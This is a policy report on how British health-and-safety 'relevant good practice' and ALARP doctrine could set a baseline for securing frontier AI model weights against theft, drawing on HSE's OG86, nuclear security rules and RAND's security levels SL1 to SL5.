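# Relevant good practice for AI model weight security: setting the baseline before cost-benefit analysis

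## Background: reasonable practicability and the theft of model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by repeatedly running data through a neural network and adjusting the numbers to improve the network's outputs. Training the most capable models, usually called frontier models, takes thousands of specialised chips and a very large budget, and the result is a file. Anyone who copies the file and has suitable hardware can run the model without its developer.

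Deciding how much a developer must do to protect model weights resembles a question that regulators of dangerous work have long faced: how far must someone who creates a risk go to reduce it, and when may they stop because of the expense? Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates factories, chemical plants and offshore platforms among much else, answers in a fixed order. The duty holder, meaning the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk, must first meet the recognised standard for that kind of risk. Arguments from cost and benefit come afterwards and apply only to measures beyond the standard. HSE has no responsibility for the security of AI models, so this report uses its doctrine as a method of reasoning. The method requires a recognised standard to start from, and it is not obvious what that would be for model weights.

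### A theft that nobody can undo

A developer that offers its model over the internet can suspend a customer's account, watch for misuse, filter requests, correct a fault or withdraw the model. These controls all act on the developer's own computers, so they don't affect a stolen copy running elsewhere. The thief can also train the copy further, at a small fraction of the original cost, until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer cannot disable a stolen copy, and anyone who holds one can make any number of others. Courts and police can reach only the holders they can find, in countries willing to help. The developer may not even notice the theft, since the original file stays where it was.

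The size of the file slows a thief somewhat. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes time to move across a monitored network but fits on a portable drive. A developer also cannot keep the weights locked away, because many machines must hold them in memory at once to serve users, and some staff need access to them for research and maintenance.

Criminals could sell a copy of the model, hold the developer to ransom, or use the model for fraud and hacking where the developer can't see it. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, already has some of the access an outsider would have to gain, and might act for money, out of conviction or under threat. States have the most time and money. An intelligence service can work on one target for years, recruit staff and tamper with equipment before delivery. RAND, an American research organisation,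 grades attackers from amateurs up to the most capable states. The groups overlap, since a state can hire criminals or place an insider. A measure that defeats a criminal gang may do little against an intelligence service, so the cost of protection depends heavily on which attacker the developer wants to stop.

### So far as is reasonably practicable

The main British law on workplace risk is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. HSE describes it as goal-setting, meaning that the Act sets what duty holders must achieve and lets them choose how. Its general duties require them to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists more often speak of reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents.

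The leading interpretation of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which predates the Act. The Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have been expected to secure the roof and walls of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it, and may omit the measure only by showing a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less cost should count. Bampton (2025), in slides on ALARP for the British Occupational Hygiene Society, quotes a further requirement from the case law that the owner must make this comparison before the accident. The timing matters a good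 deal for model weights because no later measure can undo their theft.

The gross disproportion test favours adopting safety measures in two ways. The duty holder bears the burden of proof, and a measure may be required even when its costs exceed its benefits. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject such a measure, but ALARP requires it unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1m to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1m to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously not.

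Between the extremes, the rule takes an arithmetical form in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. A duty holder may refuse a measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

Cost here means what the duty holder itself would spend or lose, less any savings from the measure. Benefit means the harm the measure would prevent, expressed in money. The disproportion factor starts above 1 and rises with the risk. HSE has never produced a formula for it, and its principles for inspectors leave the size of the factor to be argued in each case. However, HSE does not accept a duty holder's inability to afford a measure as an argument, because it applies the same standard to large and small firms.

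HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to operate and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt 300 others less badly. At HSE's 2003 values, which put one death at £1,336,800, the 20 deaths contribute 20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25, or £6,684. The injuries bring the total benefit of removing the risk to £9,283. HSE considers a disproportion factor above 10 unlikely even for consequences this severe, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. This limit is low for a disaster on that scale because the estimated probability is tiny, and at 1 in 10,000 a year it would have been about £930,000.

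Not every judge accepts that the statute requires gross disproportion. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* quotes a passage from the 2011 Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum* that calls the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". In its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed that legislation should require only what is proportionate, and that ministers, not individual regulators, should set the national standard for tolerable risk. The government supported all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026). Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government's plans include a statutory definition of "grossly disproportionate", which suggests that the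 phrase will survive in some form. HSE has also been reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors. A milder test would lower the disproportion factor towards 1, but would not by itself change what a duty holder has to do before applying the formula.

### A guard on a machine

A guard on a metal press keeps the operator's hands away from the moving parts, but it costs money to buy and maintain, and it may slow the press, a loss that HSE lets an employer count. In an invented example, the guard costs £5,000 over ten years and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a permanently disabling injury, for which HSE's 2003 value was £207,200. The benefit is then about £2,070, and the cost is 2.4 times as large. The employer must therefore fit the guard if the right factor is 3, but not if it is 2. If the employer instead puts the chance nearer 1 in 5,000, the ratio is about 12, and the employer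 would not have to fit the guard even if the factor were 10.

In practice an inspector does not need this exercise. Moving machinery is an old hazard, and *Safer, Not Necessarily Safe* (Nisbet, 2026) lists it among those with volumes of guidance and well-understood controls. The inspector compares the press with what HSE would normally expect on such a machine, and checks whether the guard suits the job and whether the employer has fitted it properly. What HSE expects here is relevant good practice, which means the standards for controlling a risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in a given kind of case. Those who set the standard have already considered risk, cost and technical feasibility, so an employer who follows it does not ordinarily have to weigh them again. HSE decides the great majority of cases this way and keeps formal cost-benefit analysis for high hazards and for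 complex or novel situations.

### When the odds are guesswork

Theft of frontier model weights looks like such a novel, high-hazard case, but a developer who went straight to the calculation would have far worse inputs than those for the press. There is no long statistical record of weight thefts, as there is of workplace injuries, partly because a successful thief may leave no trace and a victim has reasons to keep quiet. Thieves also adapt. If a developer closes one route, the attacker looks for another, so the effect of any single measure depends on the rest of the developer's security. The harm is just as uncertain because it depends on what the model can do and what the holder of the copy wants.

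Suppose a security measure costs £50m a year and a theft would do £10bn of damage (both figures are again invented). If the measure lowers the annual chance of theft by one percentage point, its benefit is £100m a year and the developer must adopt it under any factor. If it lowers the chance by a tenth of a point, the benefit is £10m, the ratio of cost to benefit is 5, and the developer's duty is open to dispute. At a hundredth of a point, the ratio is 50 and the developer may refuse. Three security teams could hold these three estimates in good faith, and it is hard to see what evidence would settle their disagreement. Every ratio would also be ten times higher if the damage were £1bn, and ten times lower if it were £100bn.

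A developer that is free to start with cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify almost any level of protection by choosing its inputs. Its errors are likely to understate the benefits of protection, because the developer pays for the security while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

HSE has a safeguard against uncertain figures, but it works poorly when the uncertainty is this large. HSE warns in its checklist that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the duty holder has used the extreme value, a ratio of costs to benefits that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. If the chance of theft is uncertain by a factor of 100 and the disproportion factor is 10, a developer using a middling estimate would have to show that costs are a thousand times the benefits before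 refusing any measure. Applied strictly, the safeguard would require developers to adopt nearly every measure anyone proposed, unless they claimed to know the odds better than they do.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, find the same weakness in estimates of AI risk generally. Data on past incidents are scarce, so estimators rely on models and expert judgment. The knowledge they need is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which have intelligence about malicious actors. This is a particular problem for estimating the risk of theft, because a developer may have little idea which foreign intelligence services are interested in it. The paper warns that companies could exploit the uncertainty to reach the results they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". Koessler and her co-authors suggest that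 regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask each to judge a single step in the chain of events. Such checks would make manipulation harder, but they would not solve the shortage of incident data.

Setting a standard before cost-benefit analysis removes much of a developer's freedom to decide on security measures using its own figures. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets relevant good practice as the minimum "irrespective of specific risk estimates". A developer that thought theft very unlikely would still have to implement the measures listed as good practice, and could use its own figures only to argue about whether to add others.

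Whoever writes the list must also guess at probabilities and harms, and a list written too early may fix the wrong measures in place. Koessler and colleagues count avoiding premature safety measures among the advantages of setting a limit on risk and letting companies decide how to stay within it. These concerns count against a list that is written hastily or never revised more than they support letting each developer start from its own estimates, because a common standard at least lets people other than the developer examine the guesses.

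### ALARP in the debate on frontier AI

The paper by Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI is also an early statement of how ALARP might apply to frontier AI. They describe two limits on risk, an arrangement common in other industries. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If a risk falls between the two limits, the company must keep reducing it until further steps would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The paper is about decisions to train or release a model. Because Koessler and colleagues distrust current risk estimates, they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits defined by what a model can do.

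Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from a safety engineering perspective in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. They argue that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity side of a risk assessment appear infinite. They offer ALARP as a way to ease this difficulty, since it lets a company go ahead once the cost of further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained. ALARP probably cannot do this alone. If the harm is infinite, any measure that lowers its probability has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. Someone has to bound the harm first, or agree on a set of measures without a cost-benefit calculation.

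Feakins and colleagues are more useful on that second possibility. They observe that engineers in established industries derive safety requirements from regulations and recognised standards, and that standards bodies can guide practice even where no statute demands a safety case. Frontier AI does not yet have this foundation. No law found so far applies ALARP to the protection of model weights.

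## How HSE uses good practice before cost-benefit analysis

HSE wrote its rules on good practice to help inspectors judge whether a company has done enough. The main text, *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), has only 17 numbered paragraphs. It is guidance, not legislation, and HSE does not expect the average duty holder to read it. But it explains who can turn a standard into good practice and what a duty holder must do once that has happened, and any baseline for model weights raises the same questions.

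### What counts as good practice

The full definition of good practice, in paragraph 2.1, covers only standards that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law "when applied to a particular ...". A company therefore cannot create good practice by writing a document and following it. A recognised standard also does not satisfy the law if a company applies it badly or to the wrong kind of case. Under HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which deals with design, "relevant" means appropriate to the activity and its risks, and up to date.

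The sources HSE accepts as good practice differ in standing. Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status. If a prosecutor proves that a company did not follow the relevant parts of a code, the court will find the company at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. A company that follows the code has done enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers. HSE's own guidance is also good practice but does not have this legal status. HSE says only that it may recognise other documents, so a respected author does not guarantee that a document will count. The documents it may recognise include guidance from other government departments, standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and guidance agreed by a trade federation or professional institution.

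Unwritten practice can also qualify if it is well defined, established and adopted by an industry. This could matter for frontier AI, where a handful of companies might protect their weights in similar ways before anyone publishes a standard. An inspector would still have to find out what the common practice was, and companies have good reasons to keep their security details secret.

HSE usually uses "best practice" to mean a standard of control above the legal minimum, but that minimum can rise. Where some companies achieve a higher standard, HSE considers it reasonable to ask others in similar work whether that standard "is now, in effect, good practice". In an industry with few companies, one developer could raise the minimum for its rivals by adopting a demanding measure. It might welcome that, since its rivals would bear the same cost, or it might hesitate to adopt a measure that it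 could not later drop.

Good practice also changes when controls become cheaper or more effective, when people learn more about the hazard, or when society stops accepting the remaining risk. It rarely becomes less strict. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's major hazards division (HID) treats relaxing controls as exceptional and gives the example of a substance that proves far less toxic than people had thought. The nearest equivalent for model weights is probably a model whose abilities are already available in one that anyone can freely download.

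### What a duty holder owes

Paragraph 3.4 confirms that relevant good practice is a minimum, and paragraph 3.5 covers risks that the law requires to be ALARP. For these risks, HSE may accept properly applied good practice in place of some or all of the work of weighing risk against sacrifice. HSE does not normally accept less protection than current good practice gives, and a duty holder who prefers another approach must assure HSE that the resulting risk is no greater.

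A duty holder who follows good practice is still bound by the legal duty, and must show HSE that the practice is relevant and up to date. Under the same rule, a developer with a certificate from some years ago would have to show that the standard behind it still suited the threat.

Meeting good practice is sometimes all that ALARP requires. In paragraph 3.6, HSE gives the example of equipment designers, manufacturers and suppliers, who can use recognised standards to fulfil their general duties under the 1974 Act. Standards work well for components that many workplaces use in the same way. They are harder to apply to a complex plant because, as HSE points out, joining separate systems may create risks that none of them had alone. A data centre could have certified servers, locks and network equipment and still be vulnerable where a maintenance contractor's laptop connects to all of them.

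Paragraph 3.7 allows HSE to ask for measures beyond good practice for high hazards, meaning those that could harm large numbers of people in a single event. Such measures may be necessary if the circumstances are not fully within the scope of the good practice. When the potential consequences are high, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure. Theft of the most capable models would plausibly qualify as a high hazard on consequences alone. A developer that met every item in a recognised standard might therefore still need further measures, and could not avoid them just by arguing that theft was unlikely.

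Paragraph 3.8 sets out five steps, in order, for such cases. A developer following them would first review how someone might steal the weights and what it already does to prevent, control and limit the damage from each kind of theft. It would then identify the relevant good practice and comply with it as far as it applied. Next, it would ask whether any other measures would effectively reduce the risk further. The fifth step, where cost is first considered, would be to adopt those that were reasonably practicable.

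When a company searches for further measures, HSE recommends starting with the safest practicable option and moving to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. A company that instead starts with the cheapest option and works upwards will tend to stop at the first one it can defend. If neither the inspectors nor the operator can identify further measures that look reasonable at first sight, HSE accepts that the risks are ALARP.

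### When the standard can give way

A duty holder may propose replacing a recognised measure with another to save money, but the saving cannot make up for weaker protection. In its checklist on cost-benefit analysis, HSE does not let duty holders use such analysis to argue against relevant good practice unless they have shown the alternative measures "unequivocally to be at least as effective".

This rule requires much less guesswork than a full cost-benefit analysis. Write the expected yearly harm from theft as

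*a* × *s* × *H*

where *a* is the number of attempts expected in a year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm from a success. The earlier difficulty was that nobody can estimate *a* or *H* with any confidence. When a developer compares a listed measure with a substitute, both appear on each side and cancel, provided that the substitute does not attract more attempts. Only the two values of *s* remain. A developer can at least investigate those, for instance by hiring a team to attack both arrangements.

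It is still hard to show "unequivocally" that a substitute is equivalent. If a hired team makes 20 independent attempts to defeat the substitute and fails every time, the true success rate could be as high as about 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The team may also be less capable than a foreign intelligence service. These tests are much better at exposing a bad substitute than at proving a good one, so developers would find it easiest to substitute measures whose advantage is plain from the design. For example, it is hard to argue that a machine with no means of sending the weights out is less secure than one that sends them out only with a manager's approval.

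HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis list three situations in which good practice cannot settle a decision: established good practice does not exist, it is out of date, or the situation is so complex that the relevance of individual good practices is questionable. HSE's example of the third is a combination of separate hazards that was not foreseen when the good practice was written. In these situations, cost-benefit analysis can help in choosing between options, but it cannot be the sole argument for a decision.

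A developer could plausibly claim at present that frontier AI meets this description, but it still could not rely on cost-benefit analysis alone. Where good practice is incomplete, or people disagree about which practices qualify, HSE tells inspectors to assess a design against the relevant good practice that people do agree on, together with general principles of good design. HSE also expects a new facility to carry no more risk than the best existing practice achieves for comparable functions. For model weights, comparable functions might include storing other valuable secrets on computers, though how comparable these are is debatable.

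When uncertainty is large, or when the worst case would harm many people, HSE also expects companies to implement measures that look reasonable at first sight. It applies the precautionary principle where there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and the science is too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule a measure out with confidence. A developer that relied on the exception would have to accept these rules too. They leave more room for dispute than a recognised standard does, because people can disagree about what looks reasonable at first sight.

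### New plant and existing plant

HSE expects more of new plant than of existing plant. Under paragraph 3.12, a new plant, installation or situation should conform to current good practice as a starting point, and its designers should then look for further measures. For existing plant, paragraph 3.10 requires the duty holder to compare what it has with current good practice and adopt the missing measures so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE accepts that the duty holder might not reasonably be able to apply everything expected of a new plant, in which case it should look for partial solutions or alternatives.

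A hypothetical security measure costs £20m to design into a new data centre and £90m to add to an existing one. Its benefit is £15m in both cases. If the measure is good practice, the developer must include it in the new data centre without further argument. In the existing one, the ratio of cost to benefit is 6, so the developer must add the measure if the disproportion factor is 10 but may decline if it is 3. Cost-benefit analysis therefore has a larger role in existing facilities than the rule against using it to argue against good practice would suggest.

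Two other provisions limit the concession. Under paragraph 3.11, the comparison starts from the current situation, and when a standards body raises a standard, the duty holder should examine whether it can bring the existing plant up to the new one. The outcome also depends on the site's circumstances and level of risk, so HSE gives no general exemption for age.

It is less clear what "new" would mean for an AI developer. Developers often train new models on computers they already have, and a much more capable model can suddenly make an ordinary data centre a far more attractive target. HSE's phrase "plant, installations or situations" is broad enough to treat the arrival of such a model as a new situation. Its design guidance supports this reading, since HSE applies the same approach to significant modifications of major hazard facilities as to new ones. If the test were the age of the building,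 a developer could keep putting its most dangerous models in older buildings with the weakest protection.

### Five recognition conditions

Before it recognises a practice, HSE has to satisfy itself that the practice is "correctly formulated", and paragraph 3.9 gives the tests. They reduce to four. The definition in paragraph 2.1 supplies one more, which comes first because without it the others establish only that a document deserves recognition:

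1. A regulator with authority over the risk has recognised the practice as satisfying the law in the relevant kind of case.
2. The practice takes account of the risk to individuals and to society, the sacrifice and the benefits, and whether the measures are technically feasible and how well they control the risk.
3. It relies as far as possible on eliminating the hazard, avoiding the risk or controlling it at source by engineering, and as little as possible on procedures and personal protective equipment.
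4. It clearly defines its scope and the circumstances in which it is relevant.
5. It is clearly specified, either in writing or as a well-defined and established practice of an industry.

The second condition is broader than it looks. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide on major accidents that has since been withdrawn, counted public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator among society's concerns. A security standard based on a careful weighing of costs might still fail this condition if it counted only the losses to the company that suffers a breach. Similarly, HSE finds that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public.

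The third condition is harder to apply to model weights, because HSE had physical hazards in mind. Deleting unneeded copies of the weights eliminates part of the hazard. A network link that physically cannot carry more than one megabit a second is an engineering control, because it would need about three months to pass a terabyte. A rule forbidding staff to copy the weights is a procedure, and works only if they obey it. Personal protective equipment has no obvious counterpart. For some threats, there are few options other than procedures. No device can tell whether an engineer with legitimate access has come under pressure from a foreign government, so a standard should not fail the condition merely because it includes staff vetting. The test is whether the standard uses procedures where an engineering control would have worked.

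The fourth condition, scope, is the one a general security standard is most likely to fail. The standard may have been written for any organisation's information, without considering the case of one file valuable enough to attract an intelligence service. The fifth condition excludes statements such as "we protect our weights with industry-leading security", which an inspector cannot check.

### OG86, a benchmark for hackable plants

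HSE has already had to find good practice in a field of computer security where standards were immature. Chemical plants and refineries depend on industrial control systems, the computers that run a process and shut it down when it becomes dangerous. An attacker who gains access to these computers could cause an explosion. In March 2017 HSE published operational guidance (OG86) for its inspectors on securing these systems, and tested it in trial inspections between November 2017 and May 2018.

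Slides from an HSE presentation show how thin the material was. Under the question "What is relevant good practice?", HSE (2019) listed four sources and added doubts about some of them:

- IEC 62443, an international series of standards on securing industrial control systems, was "in development or recently issued".
- Guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, was available.
- Older guidance from Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure carried the note "out of date?".
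- Guidance and an assessment framework from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, were new.

HSE interpreted these sources to produce OG86 because, according to the slides, "We needed a consistent benchmark for regulation". In another presentation, HSE described OG86 as providing a regulatory and technical framework "which did not exist". HSE put together a benchmark from the best documents it could find and inspected plants against it, rather than leaving each plant to work out its own costs and benefits. An authority responsible for model weights could do the same, if there were one.

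HSE judged it disproportionate to regulate every computer on a site, so operators first identify the systems directly relevant to major hazard safety or to an essential service. HSE then regulates those systems in proportion to risk. Capula, a company that works on the security of industrial systems, describes OG86 in its white paper *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026) as basic "cyber hygiene" that combined parts of the NCSC framework's basic profile with HSE's own engineering steps.

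HSE now appears to be replacing its benchmark. Two of its principal inspectors described the change to an engineering conference in *Moving from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (Evans and Buttrick, 2025), subtitled "A change in regulatory benchmark". A Capula white paper dates the change to 1 April 2026 and limits it to top-tier major hazard sites that need enhanced cyber security. That date may be unreliable, since the white paper is dated February 2026 but refers to the April deadline as past. exida's *OG-0086 is being phased out* (2026), a September notice for a training webinar, also reports a move away from OG86. However, HSE's public page on cyber security still presents OG86 as its guidance and does not mention a replacement.

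The newer standards grade protection more closely. Capula explains that an operator starts with a hazard, such as a furnace that overheats. The operator then identifies the attacks that could cause it, sets the level of security needed against them, selects controls that achieve that level and keeps evidence that they work. An inspector can trace these steps from the hazard to a particular control, or back. OG86 did not require all of these steps.

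OG86 has an important limit as a model for weight security because HSE excludes the protection of information on corporate networks from its scope. OG86 is meant to stop attackers from interfering with a process, and a chemical plant's operator would normally notice if interference caused an explosion. An AI developer has to stop attackers from copying weights, which may leave everything working as before. The precedent is much more useful for showing how HSE built and then replaced a benchmark than for the measures on the list.

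### Nuclear security and the theft of secrets

Civil nuclear security is a closer match, because its regulator must guard against thieves and spies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) approves the security plans of nuclear sites. It regulates protection against the theft and sabotage of nuclear material, as well as the security of sensitive nuclear information held anywhere in the UK. Like model weights, this information cannot be taken back once someone has copied it.

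ONR's inspectors judge the plans against its *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022). ONR first issued the principles in 2017 to move away from prescription. It defines the outcomes that security must achieve, and operators choose how to meet them. ONR describes the principles as its view of good practice and expects modern facilities to satisfy their overall intent. It also warns that they are not sufficient on their own as design or operational standards, so operators have to look elsewhere for detail.

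Much of the detail comes from standards written for government. ONR remains prescriptive about staff vetting, and it identifies two government documents on personnel security as relevant good practice. An assessment guide for inspectors also lists the Government Functional Standard on security as relevant good practice, which ONR justifies on the grounds that the standard sets out how government organisations, and outside parties handling government information, should protect that information. The revision history of ONR's *Effective cyber and information risk management* records changes to the relevant good practice that ONR takes from government, the National Technical Authority and its own work. A regulator can therefore recognise a standard that someone else wrote for a different kind of organisation, so the older standards being considered for protecting model weights have a better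 chance of being recognised.

Industry documents do not automatically count as relevant good practice. The National Nuclear Laboratory and Global Nuclear Security Partners drafted a guide to assessing the vulnerability of nuclear sites, and state in it that their guides "do not constitute relevant good practice". Despite their expertise, they left that decision to the regulator, as recognition condition 1 requires.

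ONR lets operators depart from its principles on terms much like HSE's. The operator must assure ONR that the alternative achieves equivalent outcomes, and ONR may examine the evidence in more depth than usual. If a facility was built to earlier standards, ONR judges its plan individually and considers whether other security measures make up for what the facility lacks.

An operator may argue that an improvement isn't worth the money because the facility will soon close. ONR treats this argument more strictly than HSE's general guidance does. ONR accepts an argument based mainly on a short remaining life only if the operator has irrevocably fixed the latest closing date and security is suitable until then. AI developers replace their chips every few years, so they could make the same argument about almost any data centre. Under ONR's approach, a developer that intended to move its weights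 somewhere more secure next year would still have to protect them suitably now.

### Attackers who can read the standard

The main objection to borrowing HSE's doctrine is that HSE developed it for accidents, whereas a thief can obtain the standard, assume that the developer meets it, and plan an attack on whatever it leaves out. British nuclear law separates safety from security. Security has its own legislation, and ONR notes that malicious acts would not normally count when an operator determines which preventive measures are reasonably practicable for safety.

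An attack on a petrochemical site in the Middle East, known as TRISIS, partly supports the objection. Safety engineers traditionally assume that a plant's control system and its emergency shutdown system fail independently. On that assumption, if each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. According to Capula, the attackers reached the workstation used to configure the shutdown system and uploaded altered instructions, while the operators' displays still looked normal. If a plant's two systems share such a workstation, one intrusion could disable both, and multiplying their failure rates would not show how likely that is.

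The same problem affects the rule on alternatives. Suppose the listed measures leave a thief a 5 per cent chance of success through the network and a 5 per cent chance through an insider. A developer proposes a cheaper set that would leave 1 per cent and 8 per cent. A thief who can find the weaker route will use the insider, so the chance of success rises from 5 to 8 per cent. The developer could still claim an improvement if attacks fell evenly on the two routes, as accidents might, because the average would drop from 5 to 4.5 per cent. For model weights, "at least as effective" therefore has to hold for every route an attacker might choose.

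HSE's concession to existing plant looks more dangerous when applied to model weights, for the same reason. An old chemical works poses its own risk but does not make a newer works nearby less safe. If a developer keeps copies of the same weights in five data centres, a thief needs to breach only the least secure one. However, the developer can delete the copy in an old building, a remedy that a chemical company usually lacks. Where the developer could reasonably do that, the cost of refitting the building is a poor reason for leaving the weights there.

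These points show that a fixed list is not enough, but they don't support starting with cost-benefit analysis. An attacker who adapts to a published standard will also adapt to a company's private calculation, and each adaptation makes the estimated probabilities less reliable. HSE already imposes a continuing duty to look for further measures, and security regulation needs a stronger version of that duty. ONR calls for continuous improvement partly because adversaries may become more capable, and it supplements annual security reviews with more comprehensive ones.

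Slow revision is a more serious difficulty. If Capula's date is right, HSE relied on OG86 for nine years before moving to a more demanding benchmark. A model weight baseline left in place that long would be obsolete for much of the time, because both the models and the tools for attacking computers improve so quickly. Whoever recognises such a baseline would need to set a review date from the start and be able to add a measure quickly after a new kind of attack.

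Keeping part of a standard secret can help against attackers who study it. ONR publishes its principles but withholds the annexes that grade nuclear material and information and set the level of protection for each grade. It gives the annexes only to people who need them and can protect them. This is compatible with recognition condition 5, because a practice can be clearly specified for those who apply and inspect it without being public. But outsiders cannot judge whether the secret part is demanding enough, so they have to trust the regulator.

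## Testing RAND's security levels as a baseline

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) deals only with the theft of weights from frontier AI developers, whereas most security standards cover an organisation's information in general. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and lists measures for each, which a regulator could consider as a baseline. However, RAND did not intend the list as a standard, and parts of it would need work before an inspector could use it.

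### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its concluding chapter). Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four used to work at frontier AI organisations. The rest came from government, the security industry and research on insider threats. Many therefore knew from experience what the measures would involve, although some worked for companies that would have to meet a baseline. RAND also drew on academic papers, government guidance and reports of real attacks.

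RAND compiled 38 attack vectors from these sources, or ways of getting closer to the weights, ranging from cracking a password to a military takeover of the site. It included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, if several experts attested to non-public cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely. It then sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and defined a security level for each.

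| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper limit of a typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited skills, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1m; insiders have less money but already have access |
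| SL4 | State-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10m, and help from the state |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1bn, and infrastructure built over decades |

RAND says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" the relevant attackers. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

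To decide which measures belonged at which level, RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. It recorded the answers as scores from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (over 80 per cent). A measure against an attack normally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Bribing an employee, for example, scores 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for criminal syndicates and insiders, so defences against it start at SL3. Training an agent to apply for a job scores above 1 only for states, so defences against that start at SL4. RAND then revised the lists of measures over several rounds of consultation, so the scores alone do not determine them.

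The 20 per cent cut-off is fairly lenient for repeated attacks. An attack with a 10 per cent chance of success would not call for a measure under this rule, but ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the overall risk. It also counts an attack as successful if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the chance of actual theft would be lower. The scores are useful for sorting measures into levels, but they don't show that the remaining risk at each level is small.

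### What SL2, SL3 and SL4 add

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL1 is mostly ordinary office security, such as antivirus software, regular updates and a second check on top of a password. The main additions at the next three levels are as follows.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing weights | Servers only, never laptops; 256-bit encryption; searches for stray copies | A few centrally managed copies, on machines with no less-secure uses | A physically separate system; hardware limits on the data leaving it; encryption during use, when available |
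| Limiting access | Relevant staff only, with hardware security keys; a log of every sensitive action | No direct reading of weights outside isolated networks; two people to approve changes to sensitive code; at most 20 people able to copy weights | Simple, specialised hardware on every outside connection; a 24-hour wait before changes to the code that handles weights |
| Personnel | Regular training; mock phishing emails | Background checks for everyone; screening every six months for those with access | Vetting modelled on the US programme for staff who handle nuclear weapons; occasional integrity tests |
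| Hardware | A record of all devices on the network; remote shutdown of lost ones | Devices only from suppliers that pass a security review | An audit of the source code in all hardware; automatic checks before a device can connect |
| Outside testing | A review and trial attack by an accredited company | A well-funded elite team with the system's design, its code and staff credentials | A team with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services |

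SL2 still allows the whole relevant development team access to the weights. RAND warns that this level does not cover insiders, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system protected at SL2.

SL3 deals with insiders largely by changing how researchers work. RAND suggests three arrangements. Researchers could use a small set of functions that the security team has checked, run any code in an environment that limits how much data can leave, or work freely on an isolated network in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. RAND notes that many existing workflows and tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work, satisfy none of these.

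At SL4, developers can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware to protect the most critical points. One of the main measures is a physical limit on the data that leaves the system holding the weights. RAND suggests a yearly limit of 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At six bytes to an English word, the system could send roughly 260 words a second to all its users combined. A developer could serve more people by running several systems, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit, but a popular chatbot would need many of them. RAND reports a "heated debate" between experts who are convinced that such limits barely affect legitimate use and others who are convinced that they severely harm it, and calls for more research on where to set the threshold.

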